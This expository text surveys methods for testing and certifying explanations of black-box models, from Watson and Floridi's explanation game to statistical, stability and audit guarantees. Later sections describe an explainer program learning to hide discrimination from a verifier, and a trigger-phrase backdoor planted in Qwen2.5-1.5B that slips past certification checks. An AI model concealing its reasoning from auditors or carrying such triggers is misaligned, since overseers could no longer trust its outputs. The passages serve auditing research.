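Another objection is that explanations need explaining in turn. Once Alice can answer questions about the model f, other people may ask her instead. The model, Bob and Alice then form a new algorithm, whose outputs a second Alice could ask a second Bob to explain, and so on without end. Watson and Floridi reply that each game ends when the players have recorded the scores, and that there is nothing wrong with someone starting another. They compare a chain of these games to the game of telephone, in which a message degrades as players pass it on. If each team's answers differ from the previous team's on at most 5% of inputs, the fourth team could be wrong about f on as many as 20%, so a newcomer would do better to go back to f.

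This shows that the chain can stop, but Alice also needs a reason to believe the explanation at which it stops. Bob provides that reason by comparing g's outputs with f's, since a further explanation would not provide it. He can make this comparison without explaining either function.

Alice might also ask why the model relies on the top stroke. Perhaps few of the 60,000 images in MNIST's training set show a 1 with a long top stroke. Querying f would show her what the model does but not how it learned to do it, so she would need to examine the training data.

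### Whether anything goes

Simplicity depends on what Alice can follow, and relevance on what she wants. Watson and Floridi argue that the scores are still a matter of fact once the players have fixed all the inputs, and that explanations then have a unique ordering by accuracy, simplicity and relevance. The ordering is unique for each score separately, apart from ties. But an explanation with an error of 0.05 and a complexity of 0.20 is neither better nor worse overall than one with an error of 0.20 and a complexity of 0.05, unless someone decides how much each score matters.

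The more serious worry is that whoever sets the inputs could do so after seeing the results. In the digit example, the shorter rule would have had an error of 0 instead of 0.25 if Bob had sorted the answers into "7" and "not 7". If he chose between the two codings at that point, he could make either rule look as good as the other. Alice and Bob can prevent this within a round by agreeing on the inputs before he runs the model, but the purpose of a new round is to change them. If they publish the scores from every round, not just the best one, others can at least see how many attempts it took.

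## Whether the procedure reaches the trade-off frontier

Even if Alice and Bob publish the scores of every explanation they tried, they may have missed a better one. Watson and Floridi claim that under certain conditions they won't miss one, because the procedure converges on the best trade-offs among error, complexity and irrelevance.

### Dominance and the frontier

One explanation *dominates* another if it is better on at least one score and no worse on the other two. The *trade-off frontier*, usually called the Pareto frontier, is the set of explanations that no available explanation dominates. Suppose five explanations of a prediction are available, and Alice and Bob have set limits of 0.12 for error, 0.20 for complexity and 0.35 for irrelevance. (A positive irrelevance means that even Alice's best option has a negative expected utility.)

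| Explanation | Error | Complexity | Irrelevance | On the frontier | Within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Yes | No |
| B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.35 | No | Yes |
| D | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.50 | Yes | No |
| E | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Yes | No |

C meets all three limits, so it is satisfactory, but B dominates it. A, D and E are on the frontier but unsatisfactory, because A is too complex, E has too much error, and D has too much error and too little relevance.

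Adding up the scores and taking the lowest total would be a poor way to choose. It picks E, with a total of 0.45, although E exceeds the error limit. The total, unlike dominance, also depends on the scale Alice uses for her utilities. If she divided them all by ten, none of her decisions would change, but B would have the lowest total, 0.28 against 0.36 for E.

If any of the five explanations is satisfactory, at least one on the frontier is too, because whatever dominates a satisfactory explanation also meets the limits. So if Alice and Bob know the whole frontier and nothing on it is satisfactory, they can stop looking. Watson and Floridi say they should then either relax the limits or start a new round with different inputs. But if the procedure had found only A, D and E, Alice and Bob would relax the limits unnecessarily.

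### The three conditions

Watson and Floridi claim that the procedure almost surely converges on a frontier, meaning with probability 1 as the amount of data grows, if three conditions hold:

1. Bob's families of explanation models have finite VC dimension, and so does the family of models that Alice can form.
2. Every what-if question has an *identifiable* answer, which means that the data and the stated assumptions allow only one answer.
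3. Alice is rational and updates her beliefs by Bayes' theorem.

The first condition is meant to make the error and complexity scores reliable. If a family has infinite VC dimension, as the sine-wave rules do, a low error on a sample may be no guide to the error on other inputs. With a finite VC dimension, measured errors approach the true ones as the sample grows.

The second condition ensures that Bob's data show what would happen if an input were different. He can usually meet it by running f, but that may not be enough when inputs are correlated or the question is about something outside the model. The third condition ensures that Alice has a best action with a definite expected utility, so that the relevance score exists.

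Watson and Floridi argue for convergence in a short passage, without a formal proof. Their conditions seem to make the scores well defined and, with enough data, accurate, but a procedure can correctly score every explanation it tests and still not test the ones on the frontier.

### What Bob's fitting leaves out

In the detailed instructions for a round, Bob takes each pairing of a translation into Alice's terms and a family of models, and fits the model with the lowest error on his data. Alice then questions that model. Bob doesn't search for models that she would find simpler or more relevant.

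Suppose A to E all belong to one family. Bob's fit returns A, which has the lowest error. A is too complex, so Alice and Bob conclude that their limits are too strict, even though B would have met them. Collecting more data would not help, because it would only make Bob's fit more likely to return A.

Watson and Floridi describe the frontier as a surface from which Alice can choose, but she can't choose explanations that nobody has scored. A narrower reading of the claim, that each round produces some explanation on the frontier, holds for A but can also fail. If two models tie for the lowest error, Bob's fit may return the one that is harder to follow, and the other may dominate it.

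Bob could fit a separate model for each size: the best rule with one condition, the best with two, and so on. This would give Alice more choice, but it could still miss relevant explanations. Suppose the biased bank's wealth rule were wrong for 24% of applicants and the race rule for 26%, instead of 25% each. The best rule with one condition would then be the wealth rule, and Alice would never see the race rule. The relevance score can't prevent this, because it only compares explanations that Alice receives. Bob could get the race rule by using a translation that leaves out wealth, so the result depends on which translations he tries.

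A different problem is that the complexity score depends on how many questions Alice asks. As she asks more, her model h approaches the best approximation to g that she can form. If she can represent g exactly, her mistakes eventually disappear and g's complexity falls to 0. In the digit example, one further question reduced the complexity of Bob's rule from 0.5 to 0. So with unlimited questions, every explanation that Alice can represent exactly would be equally simple. The score distinguishes these explanations only if her questions are limited, but the convergence argument assumes a large number of them. Alice and Bob would need to fix the number beforehand and treat it as part of the definition of complexity.

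### The number of possible translations

Watson and Floridi also claim that a round takes polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This assumes that each step in the round takes polynomial time, which is not always true. For example, finding the linear rule with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Bob would probably use a faster method that finds a good rule but not necessarily the best one.

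Watson and Floridi acknowledge a more serious exception, the choice of translation. If Bob only has to decide which of d features to keep, he has 2^d options, which is about a million for 20 features and about 10^236 for the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit. These options don't include the pen strokes that Alice wanted, because Bob has to compute those from many pixels rather than select them. They say that Bob must restrict the options to those likely to interest Alice, and that the best way to do so depends on the context. That is sensible, but the time limit then applies only after someone has chosen which translations to try.

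Restricting the options may not be enough. With 50 features and at most three in any explanation, there are 20,875 possible selections. A computer that took one second for each would finish in under six hours. But Alice also has to question every explanation, which would take nearly 3,500 hours at ten minutes each. She would also remember the earlier explanations, so the later ones would probably seem simpler than if she had heard them first.

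### An algorithm that finds the whole frontier

*Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models* (Torfah, Shah and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that searches for the whole frontier, but it uses only two scores. *Correctness* is the share of sampled inputs for which an explanation agrees with the black box. *Explainability* is higher for explanations that are small and use conditions the user prefers. The explanations are decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can rejoin. The user fixes the list of possible conditions and the maximum number of decision points in advance.

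In one example, a plane uses a camera to follow the centre line of a runway, and a black box decides whether to trust the camera system. The frontier includes these diagrams:

| Diagram | Correctness | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Most explainable | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Balanced | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Most correct | 0.94 | 0.71 |

According to the balanced diagram, the system is trustworthy in the morning if the plane starts within 2.5 metres of the line, and at any time if it starts within 0.5 metres. Giving up four points of correctness makes the explanation much easier to read.

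Torfah and colleagues find such diagrams by solving a *weighted maximum satisfiability* problem. The solver must satisfy all the hard constraints, which define a valid diagram, while maximizing the total weight of the soft constraints it satisfies. Each sampled input has a soft constraint that rewards agreement with the black box on that input, and other soft constraints reward preferred conditions and unused decision points. The solution with the highest total weight must be on the frontier, because any diagram that dominated it would have a higher total.

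The algorithm repeats this search in smaller and smaller regions:

1. It starts with the full range of explainability and a minimum correctness of zero.
2. The solver finds the diagram with the highest total in the current region. If there is none, the algorithm drops the region.
3. If the diagram's correctness is above the region's minimum, it is on the frontier. The algorithm records it and creates two new regions. One contains more explainable diagrams and keeps the old minimum. The other contains less explainable diagrams, which must be more correct than the one just found.
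4. If the diagram's correctness is not above the minimum, an earlier diagram dominates it. The algorithm discards it and continues with the less explainable part of the region.
5. It stops when no regions are left.

Suppose the solver gives the two scores equal weight and the three diagrams in the table are the whole frontier. The first search finds the balanced diagram, which has the highest total, 1.79. A search limited to diagrams with explainability above 0.89 then finds the most explainable diagram.

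The algorithm needs a correctness above 0.90 when explainability is below 0.89. The solver might first return a diagram with a correctness of 0.88 and an explainability of 0.85, totaling 1.73. The algorithm discards this diagram. It can also rule out explainabilities between 0.85 and 0.89, because a diagram there with a correctness above 0.90 would have had a higher total, above 1.75. It then searches below 0.85 and finds the most correct diagram. Searches of the remaining gaps find nothing new.

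Torfah and colleagues prove that every diagram the algorithm returns is on the frontier, and that it returns one diagram for every pair of scores on the frontier. Trying different weights in a single sum does not guarantee this. Consider three explanations with these errors and complexities:

| Explanation | Error | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Q | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| R | 0.30 | 0.05 |

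None of P, Q and R dominates another, but whatever weights Bob chooses, P or R has a lower weighted total than Q. If the limits are 0.25 for error and 0.35 for complexity, only Q is satisfactory, and Bob will never find it by minimizing a weighted sum.

The researchers tested the algorithm on the runway example and two neural networks, one of which predicted loan decisions. With diagrams of up to seven decision points, it found three to seven frontier points in each run. A typical search took less than 20 seconds, and the slowest took about 22 minutes.

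The proof applies to the sampled inputs, which numbered 333 in one of the runway runs. To extend it to the whole black box, the researchers assumed that some diagram in the family matches the black box exactly, which seems doubtful for neural networks. Without this assumption, they would have needed about 14,000 inputs by their formula.

This is a much stronger guarantee than Watson and Floridi provide, but it covers less. Nobody tests whether a reader can follow the diagrams, and there is no separate score for relevance. Someone also has to choose the list of conditions, so the problem of translation remains. The family must also be finite. Torfah and colleagues leave infinite families with finite VC dimension to future work and expect them to need a different kind of solver. Watson and Floridi's first condition allows such families, which is further reason to think that the condition does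 not by itself provide a way to search them.

### When the explainer may mislead

So far Bob has been on Alice's side, but an explainer who works for the bank may not be. Computer scientists have long studied how to check claims from a source that might be lying. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) applies one of these methods to explanation.

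Their system has three players, all of them computer programs. Arthur must classify an input after seeing only a small part of it. Merlin chooses parts that help Arthur get the right answer, while Morgana chooses parts that might lead him to the wrong one. Arthur doesn't know which of them chose the part he sees, and he may answer "don't know".

Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could develop a private code. Suppose sea and sky are equally common in pictures of boats and pictures of islands. Merlin could show Arthur a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur would always be right, but the patches would be worthless as explanations. Morgana can exploit this code by showing him the sky from a picture of a boat, so he learns not to rely on it.

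The guarantee concerns the *precision* of Merlin's choices, which is the average chance that another input containing the same part belongs to the same class. Let c be the share of inputs that Arthur fails to classify correctly with Merlin's help, and s the share on which Morgana fools him, each taken from whichever class is worse. If the two classes are equally common, Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

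precision ≥ 1 − c − ks / (1 − c + ks).

If c and s are both 0.05, the precision is at least 0.90 when k is 1 and at least 0.71 when k is 6.

The number k is larger both when Morgana is worse than Merlin at finding the parts that persuade Arthur, and when some features are spread out in one class but concentrated in a few inputs in the other. Suppose one class consists of six pictures with a different fruit in each, and one picture of six different fish. The other class has six pictures with a different one of those fish in each, and one picture of all six fruits. Each fruit appears once in each class, so Arthur can't tell the class from seeing an apple. Yet if he treats any fruit as a sign of the first class and any fish as a sign of the second, he is right about 12 of the 14 pictures. Morgana can fool him only on the other two.

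Wäldchen and colleagues used census data to show what the method can detect. They removed marital status and relationship from the data, because Merlin could use these to communicate a person's sex. They then trained the system to make hiring decisions that accepted only men, let Merlin reveal one fact about each person, and penalised him for revealing their sex. When Arthur did not have to resist Morgana, Merlin hid the discrimination by revealing education for men and working hours for women. Once the researchers required Arthur to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time, Merlin went back to revealing sex under the same penalty. Under a larger penalty he concealed it, but Arthur's accuracy fell to 45%, so the system could no longer discriminate.

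Alice could not apply this guarantee directly to the bank's existing model, because Arthur is a new classifier that must be trained together with Merlin and Morgana. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that regulators could require firms to use such classifiers for decisions like hiring, with an auditor supplying Morgana. The auditor's Morgana would need to be about as capable as the firm's Merlin. The theorem covers only two classes, and nobody can currently check whether a real dataset has the fruit-and-fish problem. The method has the advantage of not requiring an honest explainer, but it can't locate a frontier among the three scores, because the theorem doesn't address whether Alice can understand the features Merlin picks or whether they matter to her.

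### Agreement without perfect rationality

The least realistic condition is that Alice is a rational Bayesian. Research on agreement suggests a weaker one. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two Bayesians who start with the same beliefs cannot knowingly disagree about a probability, even if they have seen different evidence. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) shows that a doctor and a model can reach agreement without being Bayesians, as long as their predictions are calibrated in a particular way.

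The doctor and the model see different information about each patient and take turns stating the probability that the patient is ill. They stop when their estimates are within ε of each other, and later learn whether the patient is ill. Suppose the doctor says 60% and the model replies 80%. The model is *conversation calibrated* if, among all patients for whom this exchange took place at the same point in the conversation, 80% turn out to be ill. The doctor's replies must meet the same condition.

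If both meet this condition over enough patients, they agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds in all but a fraction δ of cases. The bound holds because the average squared error falls by at least ε² whenever a calibrated reply differs from the previous estimate by at least ε. For ε = δ = 0.1, that is at least 0.01 per round. If more than 10% of conversations went on for over 1,000 rounds, the total reduction would be more than 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1, which is impossible because the average squared error of a probability cannot start above 1.

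A thousand rounds is far too many for a doctor, but this bound is a worst case. If the two exchange recommended treatments instead of probabilities, the bound is 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds in this example. Collina and colleagues show how to convert any predictive model into one that approximately satisfies its side of the condition. Bayesians whose initial beliefs are correct satisfy it automatically.

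Agreement does not mean that the two have used all their information. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, construct an example of this. In a medical version, three signs a, b and c are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the probability that a treatment is right is

0.50 + 0.20a + 0.15ab + 0.10abc.

The doctor sees a and c, and the model sees b. Suppose a = 1, b = −1 and c = 1. The true probability is then 0.45, so the doctor should not treat. She doesn't know b, so the last two terms average out, and she estimates 0.70 and recommends treatment. The model infers from this that a = 1, estimates 0.55, and also recommends treatment. It would have recommended treatment whatever b was, so the doctor learns nothing about b, and they agree on the wrong action. If they exchange probabilities instead, the doctor can tell from the model's 0.55 that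 b = −1, and she corrects her estimate to 0.45. With these numbers, exchanging only recommendations leads to the worse action in a quarter of cases.

*Collaborative Prediction* (2025) proves that when two Bayesians agree, their prediction is at least as accurate as the best linear function of all the features either of them has. This guarantee is useful when features contribute separately. In the treatment example, however, the best linear function of the three signs uses only a, so a prediction that ignores b and c could still meet the guarantee.

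Exchanging probabilities helps only if they are reliable. Shi and colleagues had language models solve mazes together, with each model seeing a different view of the maze. The models' stated probabilities were often no more useful than simple recommendations. Correcting these probabilities for bias improved performance for all the models they tested.

The advantage of calibration for Watson and Floridi's procedure is that people can check it. A hospital that explains many diagnoses can compare its doctors' probabilities with what turned out to be true. Nobody can check in this way whether a doctor is a perfect Bayesian. But a refused loan applicant has only one case and may never learn the truth about it, so her calibration is no easier to establish than her rationality.

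Agreement also doesn't require an explanation, because the doctor and the model can settle on 80% without either receiving the other's reasons. Their exchange is about the patient rather than the model, as in the two-way intelligibility protocol. The theorem could support the part of the procedure in which Alice updates her beliefs, but it doesn't provide an explanation model g or a way to test whether she can follow one.

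### Searching first and asking Alice afterwards

Bob could search more thoroughly without taking too much of Alice's time. Once they had agreed on a translation and a finite family of rules, he could use an algorithm like that of Torfah and colleagues to find the frontier between error and length. Alice would then question only the explanations on that frontier. If there were seven and each took ten minutes, she would need 70 minutes.

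Bob might still discard explanations that Alice would have preferred. If "at least one of these six problems" and "an odd number of these three problems" were equally accurate, the search would keep only the second because it is shorter, even though it is probably harder to apply. The search could also drop the race rule in favour of a slightly more accurate wealth rule of the same length. Bob could prevent this by giving extra weight to conditions that are relevant to Alice's decision, or by running a separate search for each of her hypotheses.

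## Statistical certificates from queries

However Bob finds an explanation, he measures its error on a sample of inputs, and another sample might have given a different figure. To turn the measured error into a guarantee, he has to state how large the true error could be and how likely his test was to reveal an error that large.

### From a measured error to a limit

Suppose Bob fixes g and states a neighbourhood, including how he will draw inputs from it. He then draws 300 inputs independently, and f and g agree on all of them. If g disagreed with f on 1% of the neighbourhood, each query would have a 99% chance of missing the disagreement, and all 300 would miss it with probability 0.99^300, or about 0.049. If g disagreed more often, that probability would be smaller. Bob can therefore say with 95% confidence that g disagrees with f on at most about 1% of the neighbourhood. He doesn't need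 to know how f works, and the calculation doesn't depend on the number of features.

When there are no disagreements, the 95% limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of queries. About 60 queries give a limit of 5%, and about 3,000 give 0.1%. Bob can still get a weaker certificate if he finds a few disagreements. With 3 disagreements in 300 queries, the measured error is 1% and the limit is about 2.6%.

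The 95% applies to the test, not to each certificate it produces. Suppose a regulator passes any explanation with no disagreements in 300 queries, and firms submit 1,000 explanations, each wrong on slightly more than 1% of its neighbourhood. Nearly 50 would pass, and all their certificates would be false. If most of the submissions were much more accurate, few certificates would be false.

### Correcting for selection

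The calculation assumes that Bob chose g before he drew the inputs. Suppose instead that he tries ten explanations on the same 300 queries and reports one that made no mistakes. If all ten are wrong 1% of the time, the chance that at least one makes no mistakes on those queries could be as high as 10 × 0.049, or 49%. He can bring the total risk back to 5% by allowing each explanation a risk of 0.5%, which takes 528 queries because 0.99^528 is just under 0.005.

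| Explanations tried | Queries needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 299 |
| 10 | 528 |
| 1,000 | 986 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,673 |

The number grows slowly because each additional query multiplies the risk by 0.99. The corrected test also covers the whole list at once, so Alice can question all the explanations that passed and keep whichever she likes.

The list must include every explanation Bob might have reported, even those he discarded. If he revises g after seeing where it fails, the revised version was not on the list, and the simplest remedy is to test it on 300 fresh inputs. He also has to fix the number of queries in advance. If he started again after each disagreement, even an explanation that is wrong 2% of the time would eventually get 300 agreements in a row, after about 21,000 queries on average.

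### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate limits how often g is wrong but doesn't show which applicants it is wrong about. If 1% of applicants are self-employed, g could be wrong about all of them and still meet a 1% limit. Alice can ask Bob to check her own case separately, which takes one query. The certificate no longer applies once the bank retrains f.

Whoever chooses the neighbourhood has considerable influence over which explanations pass. The biased bank in the earlier example refuses only applicants who are both poor and black, so the wealth rule matches its decisions perfectly among black applicants. If the bank chose "applicants of the same race as Alice" as the neighbourhood, the wealth rule would pass any number of queries, and the certificate would not show that a poor white applicant gets the loan. Counting disagreements within the neighbourhood cannot detect this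 failure of relevance.

Simplicity needs a separate test on Alice, but the same arithmetic applies. If she correctly predicts g for 20 new applicants, her measured complexity is 0, but we can conclude with 95% confidence only that she is wrong about g at most 14% of the time. Adding a 1% limit on g's own error over the same inputs limits her mistakes about f to 15%, but with only 90% confidence, because either limit could be wrong.

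### Severe testing

In 2022 Watson argued that explanations need error rates of this kind and that popular methods such as LIME and SHAP don't supply them. He pointed out that a black-box model at least has a record of accuracy on test cases. If its explanation has no such record, anyone who offers the explanation as a reason to trust the model still needs a reason to trust the explanation.

Watson takes his standard from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who holds that we have evidence for a claim only if it has passed a *severe* test, one that would probably have exposed the claim's flaws. Watson wants a low risk of passing a bad explanation and a low risk of failing a good one. Bob's test keeps the first risk low but not the second. An explanation that is wrong only 0.1% of the time still has a 26% chance of failing, because it needs just one disagreement in 300 queries to fail. If Bob used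 1,000 queries and allowed up to four disagreements, an explanation that is wrong 1% of the time would pass about 3% of the time, and one that is wrong 0.1% of the time would fail only about 0.4% of the time.

Watson complains that local explanations rarely come with the range of inputs over which they hold. Suppose f(x) = x³ − x, and Bob fits a straight line around x = 0. If he uses inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, the slope is about −0.99. Between −1.29 and 1.29 it is about 0, and between −2 and 2 it is 1.4. The same feature therefore appears to lower the output, have no effect or raise it, depending on the width of the range. Watson considers adding standard errors to the weights, which would show how much they vary from sample to sample. But with enough data all three slopes would have tiny standard errors, and he acknowledges that standard errors do not help when the relationship is not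 linear. He suggests looking at how the weights change as the neighbourhood grows.

Many queries do not make a test severe if they are the wrong ones. Without edited pictures, even 300,000 queries might not have shown whether the horse classifier relied on the horse or the watermark.

### Searching for the region where an explanation holds

Bob could also keep the explanation fixed and ask how wide a neighbourhood it can cover. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for this called Ecertify, which needs only queries. The paper defines fidelity at an input as 1 minus the gap between f and g there. Given a threshold such as 0.75, Ecertify looks for the largest cube around the explained input in which fidelity reaches the threshold everywhere. The cube extends the same distance w in both directions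 along every feature.

The algorithm tries one width at a time. It uses up to Q queries to look for a point in the cube where fidelity is too low. If it finds none, it certifies the cube and tries a wider one, querying only the part it has not yet searched. If it finds a low-fidelity point, it tries the width halfway between the current cube's and that of the last certified cube.

In the earlier example, f(x) = x² and g(x) = 2x − 1 is its tangent at x = 1. Fidelity is 1 − (x − 1)², so it stays at or above 0.75 up to a distance of 0.5 from x = 1. Starting from 0.2, the algorithm would certify 0.2 and 0.4, reject 0.8 and 0.6, and then certify 0.5.

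Dhurandhar and colleagues compare three ways of choosing the points. The first samples them uniformly at random. The second picks centres and samples around them, using more centres in each round. The third also starts with centres, but repeatedly drops the half with the highest fidelity around them and concentrates its sampling on the rest.

Their guarantee for even sampling follows from the same reasoning as the 300-query test. Suppose fidelity falls below the threshold by at least ε somewhere in the region, and let p be the share of the region where fidelity is within ε of its lowest value. The chance that Q queries all miss this share is at most e^(−pQ). For p = 1% and Q = 300, this is about 5%.

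Since p is unknown, the researchers estimate it from the fidelities they sampled, using either the threshold or the lowest fidelity they found in place of the true minimum. In doing so, they assume that the region should pass, which is what the certificate was supposed to establish. If all the queries missed a small pocket of low-fidelity points, the estimate will not reflect it.

Such pockets can be very small when there are many features. If g fails only where all 20 features are in the upper half of their ranges, it fails in about a millionth of the cube, and 10,000 evenly spread queries would have about a 1% chance of finding the failure. The third strategy can do better if fidelity declines gradually towards the pocket, since it can follow the decline, but not if fidelity drops suddenly. So without further assumptions, Bob can certify that g rarely fails in the cube, but not that it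 never does.

The experiments included an artificial function of d inputs for which the correct width is 1/d. With 1,000 inputs and 10,000 queries per width, all three strategies came within 10% of the correct width on average. They took between 0.6 and 14 seconds, compared with 289 seconds for an existing optimisation tool that the researchers adapted to the task. But some of the certified regions were too wide. With ten inputs the correct width is 0.1, and the second strategy averaged 0.117 over ten runs, even with 10,000 queries per width. In the corners of a cube that size, fidelity is about 0.71, below the certified 0.75.

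On real data, including credit records with 23 features, LIME's explanations usually held over wider regions than SHAP's. SHAP typically matches f exactly at the explained input, while LIME may be less accurate there but more accurate further away. For one applicant, LIME's fidelity was below 0.75 even at her own input, so its explanation had no certified region.

The researchers also checked whether other applicants inside a certified region would receive similar explanations. For 22 explanations, the five most important features overlapped by 85% on average with those of applicants inside the region and by 77% with those of applicants outside, a real but modest difference.

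A threshold of 0.75 would be too lax for a loan. It allows g to differ from f by 0.25, so g could return 0.35, a refusal, when f returns 0.55, an approval. Bob would do better to count g's wrong decisions or use a much higher threshold.

### Guarantees of stability

A list of important features contains no formula for g, so Bob can't compare g's outputs with f's. He can instead test whether the prediction is *stable*, for example by keeping the listed features, restoring some of the others at random, and checking whether the prediction changes. Earlier methods for guaranteeing stability needed a heavily smoothed classifier, which replaces f's output with the average of its outputs on many randomly altered copies of the input. The guarantee then applies to the smoothed model, but Alice wants to know about f, the model that refused her.

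*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces *soft stability*, a probabilistic version of the stability requirement, and an algorithm that certifies it by sampling. The algorithm works with any model and attribution method, and the paper tests it on images and text. The paper also reports that mild smoothing balances accuracy and stability better than the heavy smoothing of earlier methods.

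Sampling takes few trials here because it only has to estimate a single proportion. By a standard inequality, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) random trials are enough to estimate a proportion to within ε with confidence 1 − δ. If Bob wants to estimate how often the prediction survives to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, 185 trials are enough. For 5 percentage points, 738 are enough.

A stable explanation may be only one of several. For the earlier applicant with four problems, either of the two pairs that guarantee a refusal would be a perfectly stable explanation.

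### Auditing an explainer you don't trust

So far Bob has been able to query f as he likes, but people who receive explanations from a company usually can't. They could pool the decisions and explanations they received and look for inconsistencies. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask how many cases they would need.

In this setting, the company gives each person a decision and an explanation, consisting of a region around that person and a simple rule that supposedly matches f there. The auditor sees a random sample of people with their decisions and explanations, but cannot submit inputs. An explanation is bad if its rule disagrees with f on more than a share γ of the people in its region. The auditor wants to estimate what proportion of the explanations are bad.

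To check Alice's explanation, the auditor needs other people in Alice's region. Finding 300 of them takes about 30,000 cases if the region contains 1% of all applicants, and about 3 million if it contains 0.01%.

If she has only one other person in each region, she can't determine how many explanations are bad by combining evidence from many regions. Suppose every explanation at one company is wrong on 10% of its region, while at another company half the explanations are perfect and half are wrong on 20%. In both cases she will find a disagreement in about 10% of the regions. Yet if γ is 15%, the first company has no bad explanations, while half of the second company's are bad. To tell the two companies apart, she needs regions with several people in them.

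Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove a general version of this. If the smallest region contains a share λ of the population, the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. With too few cases, for any auditing method there is some model and some explainer for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. They also give a method that succeeds with a number of cases proportional to 1/λ, so the size of the regions is the main obstacle. Leaving out constants and logarithms, this method still needs about a million cases if each region contains 1% of people, γ is 10%, and the auditor accepts a 10% tolerance around that limit.

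A region can cover far less than 1% of the data. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, and f gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. Any linear explanation that covers a ball around a point on the outer sphere is either wrong on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of the data. When d = 20, that fraction is less than one in a billion.

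Short rules about a few features are easier to check. The anchor described earlier covered 12% of texts, so about 2,500 texts would supply 300 for checking it. The theorem doesn't apply to SHAP because a SHAP explanation doesn't include a region or rule that an auditor could compare with other people's decisions. This makes SHAP explanations harder to audit in this way.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that such explanations are trustworthy, and that an outside auditor needs more access to the model, but they leave open what kind. Being allowed to submit inputs helps a lot in checking a single explanation. The auditor can construct 300 inputs inside Alice's region, however rare such people are, as long as the auditor can tell which combinations of features are realistic. The auditor also has to make sure that the company isn't showing her a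 different model. Checking that the model reproduces past decisions would help, although a company could build a substitute that passes this check.

Even a successful audit establishes only that the rules match the decisions. As the researchers stress, explanations can do this and still mislead.

### Can certified predictions take the place of certified explanations?

Companies more often certify a model's predictions than its explanations. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, argue that certifying predictions is never enough to certify explanations. They define a prediction certificate as anything one can calculate from the inputs, true outcomes and predictions in the certification data. This includes accuracy, calibration, and *conformal coverage*, which is how often a set of possible answers includes the true one.

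Their proof compares two models. Suppose a bank's model f ignores a referral-code field, while f′ is the same except that it adds 1 to the score whenever the field is filled in. If the field is blank in all the certification data, the two models make identical predictions, so every prediction certificate gives them the same result. But only f′ is sensitive to the field, so comparing their sensitivities reveals the difference. If applicants later start filling in the field, f′ will approve people whom f would refuse. Shakhovska and colleagues show that one can make both the difference in sensitivity and the loss of accuracy any size up to fixed limits.

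The proof is sound, but it relies on the certification data never containing a referral code. Anyone who can query f′ can fill in that field and see the score rise by 1. The researchers say that detecting the problem requires access to the model's structure, so certification against it is impossible for models available only through a company's interface. That follows only if the auditor is limited to inputs like those in the certification data. Otherwise, she can detect the problem without seeing any weights by changing the right field and querying the model.

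Their explanation certificate also differs from Bob's because it measures how far a model's sensitivities have moved from those of a trusted reference model. A perfectly accurate explanation of f′ would mention the referral code, but f′ would still fail their certificate. Bob's certificate has the same weakness as a prediction certificate. If he draws only inputs with a blank referral code field, an explanation that leaves out the code will agree with f′ every time.

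Sensitivity can miss a hidden feature too. Suppose the input is a number v between 0 and 1, and f′ adds to the score only when v exceeds 0.5. At v = 0, f′ and f both have zero slope.

The experiments give the claim mixed support. In one, the researchers trained a simple text classifier on messages from Telegram channels to predict which would be widely forwarded. They simulated an attacker who planted a rare cue in some training messages and later added it to other messages. As the share of altered messages in the widely forwarded class rose to 80%, the attack's success rate rose from 28% to 88%. Coverage stayed at its target of 90%, and accuracy on similarly altered data rose from 73% to 89%.

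The measure of change in the explanation rose with the attack, from 0.10 to 0.18. But the researchers set the limit at 0.20, so the compromised model would have passed. A clean model trained on 2,400 messages also scored 0.18, so a score that high can occur without an attack.

In another experiment, Shakhovska and colleagues planted a trigger phrase in a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Once a fifth of the training texts in one class contained the phrase, the attack succeeded 99% of the time, while coverage on clean texts hardly changed. The explanation check did not detect the trigger either, because it too used only clean texts. They report this as a limit of their method.

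They also found that coverage fell as the messages became more recent, while the explanation measure worsened when training data were scarce. They take this to show that the two certificates detect different failures. The effect of scarce training data is real, but the explanation measure could not have responded to newer messages, because they calculated it from the trained model's weights, which do not change with the test messages.

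An auditor with query access should try unusual inputs as well as typical ones. If the bank's model has 50 yes-or-no fields, changing each field in turn for one applicant takes 50 queries and would expose a referral code that works on its own. Changing every pair takes another 1,225. Both checks would miss a trigger that needs ten particular fields at once. There are about 10 billion sets of ten to try, so ruling out such a trigger would probably take a proof that uses the model's internals.

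## Logical certificates from proof

A proof can rule out a trigger that depends on ten particular fields at once, because it covers every combination of values those fields could take. To certify an explanation this way, Bob proves that the features it names are a sufficient reason for the prediction.

### Finding a sufficient reason

Let x be the input that Bob is explaining and S a set of its features. S is a sufficient reason for the prediction f(x) if

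f(x_S, z_rest) = f(x) for every possible input z.

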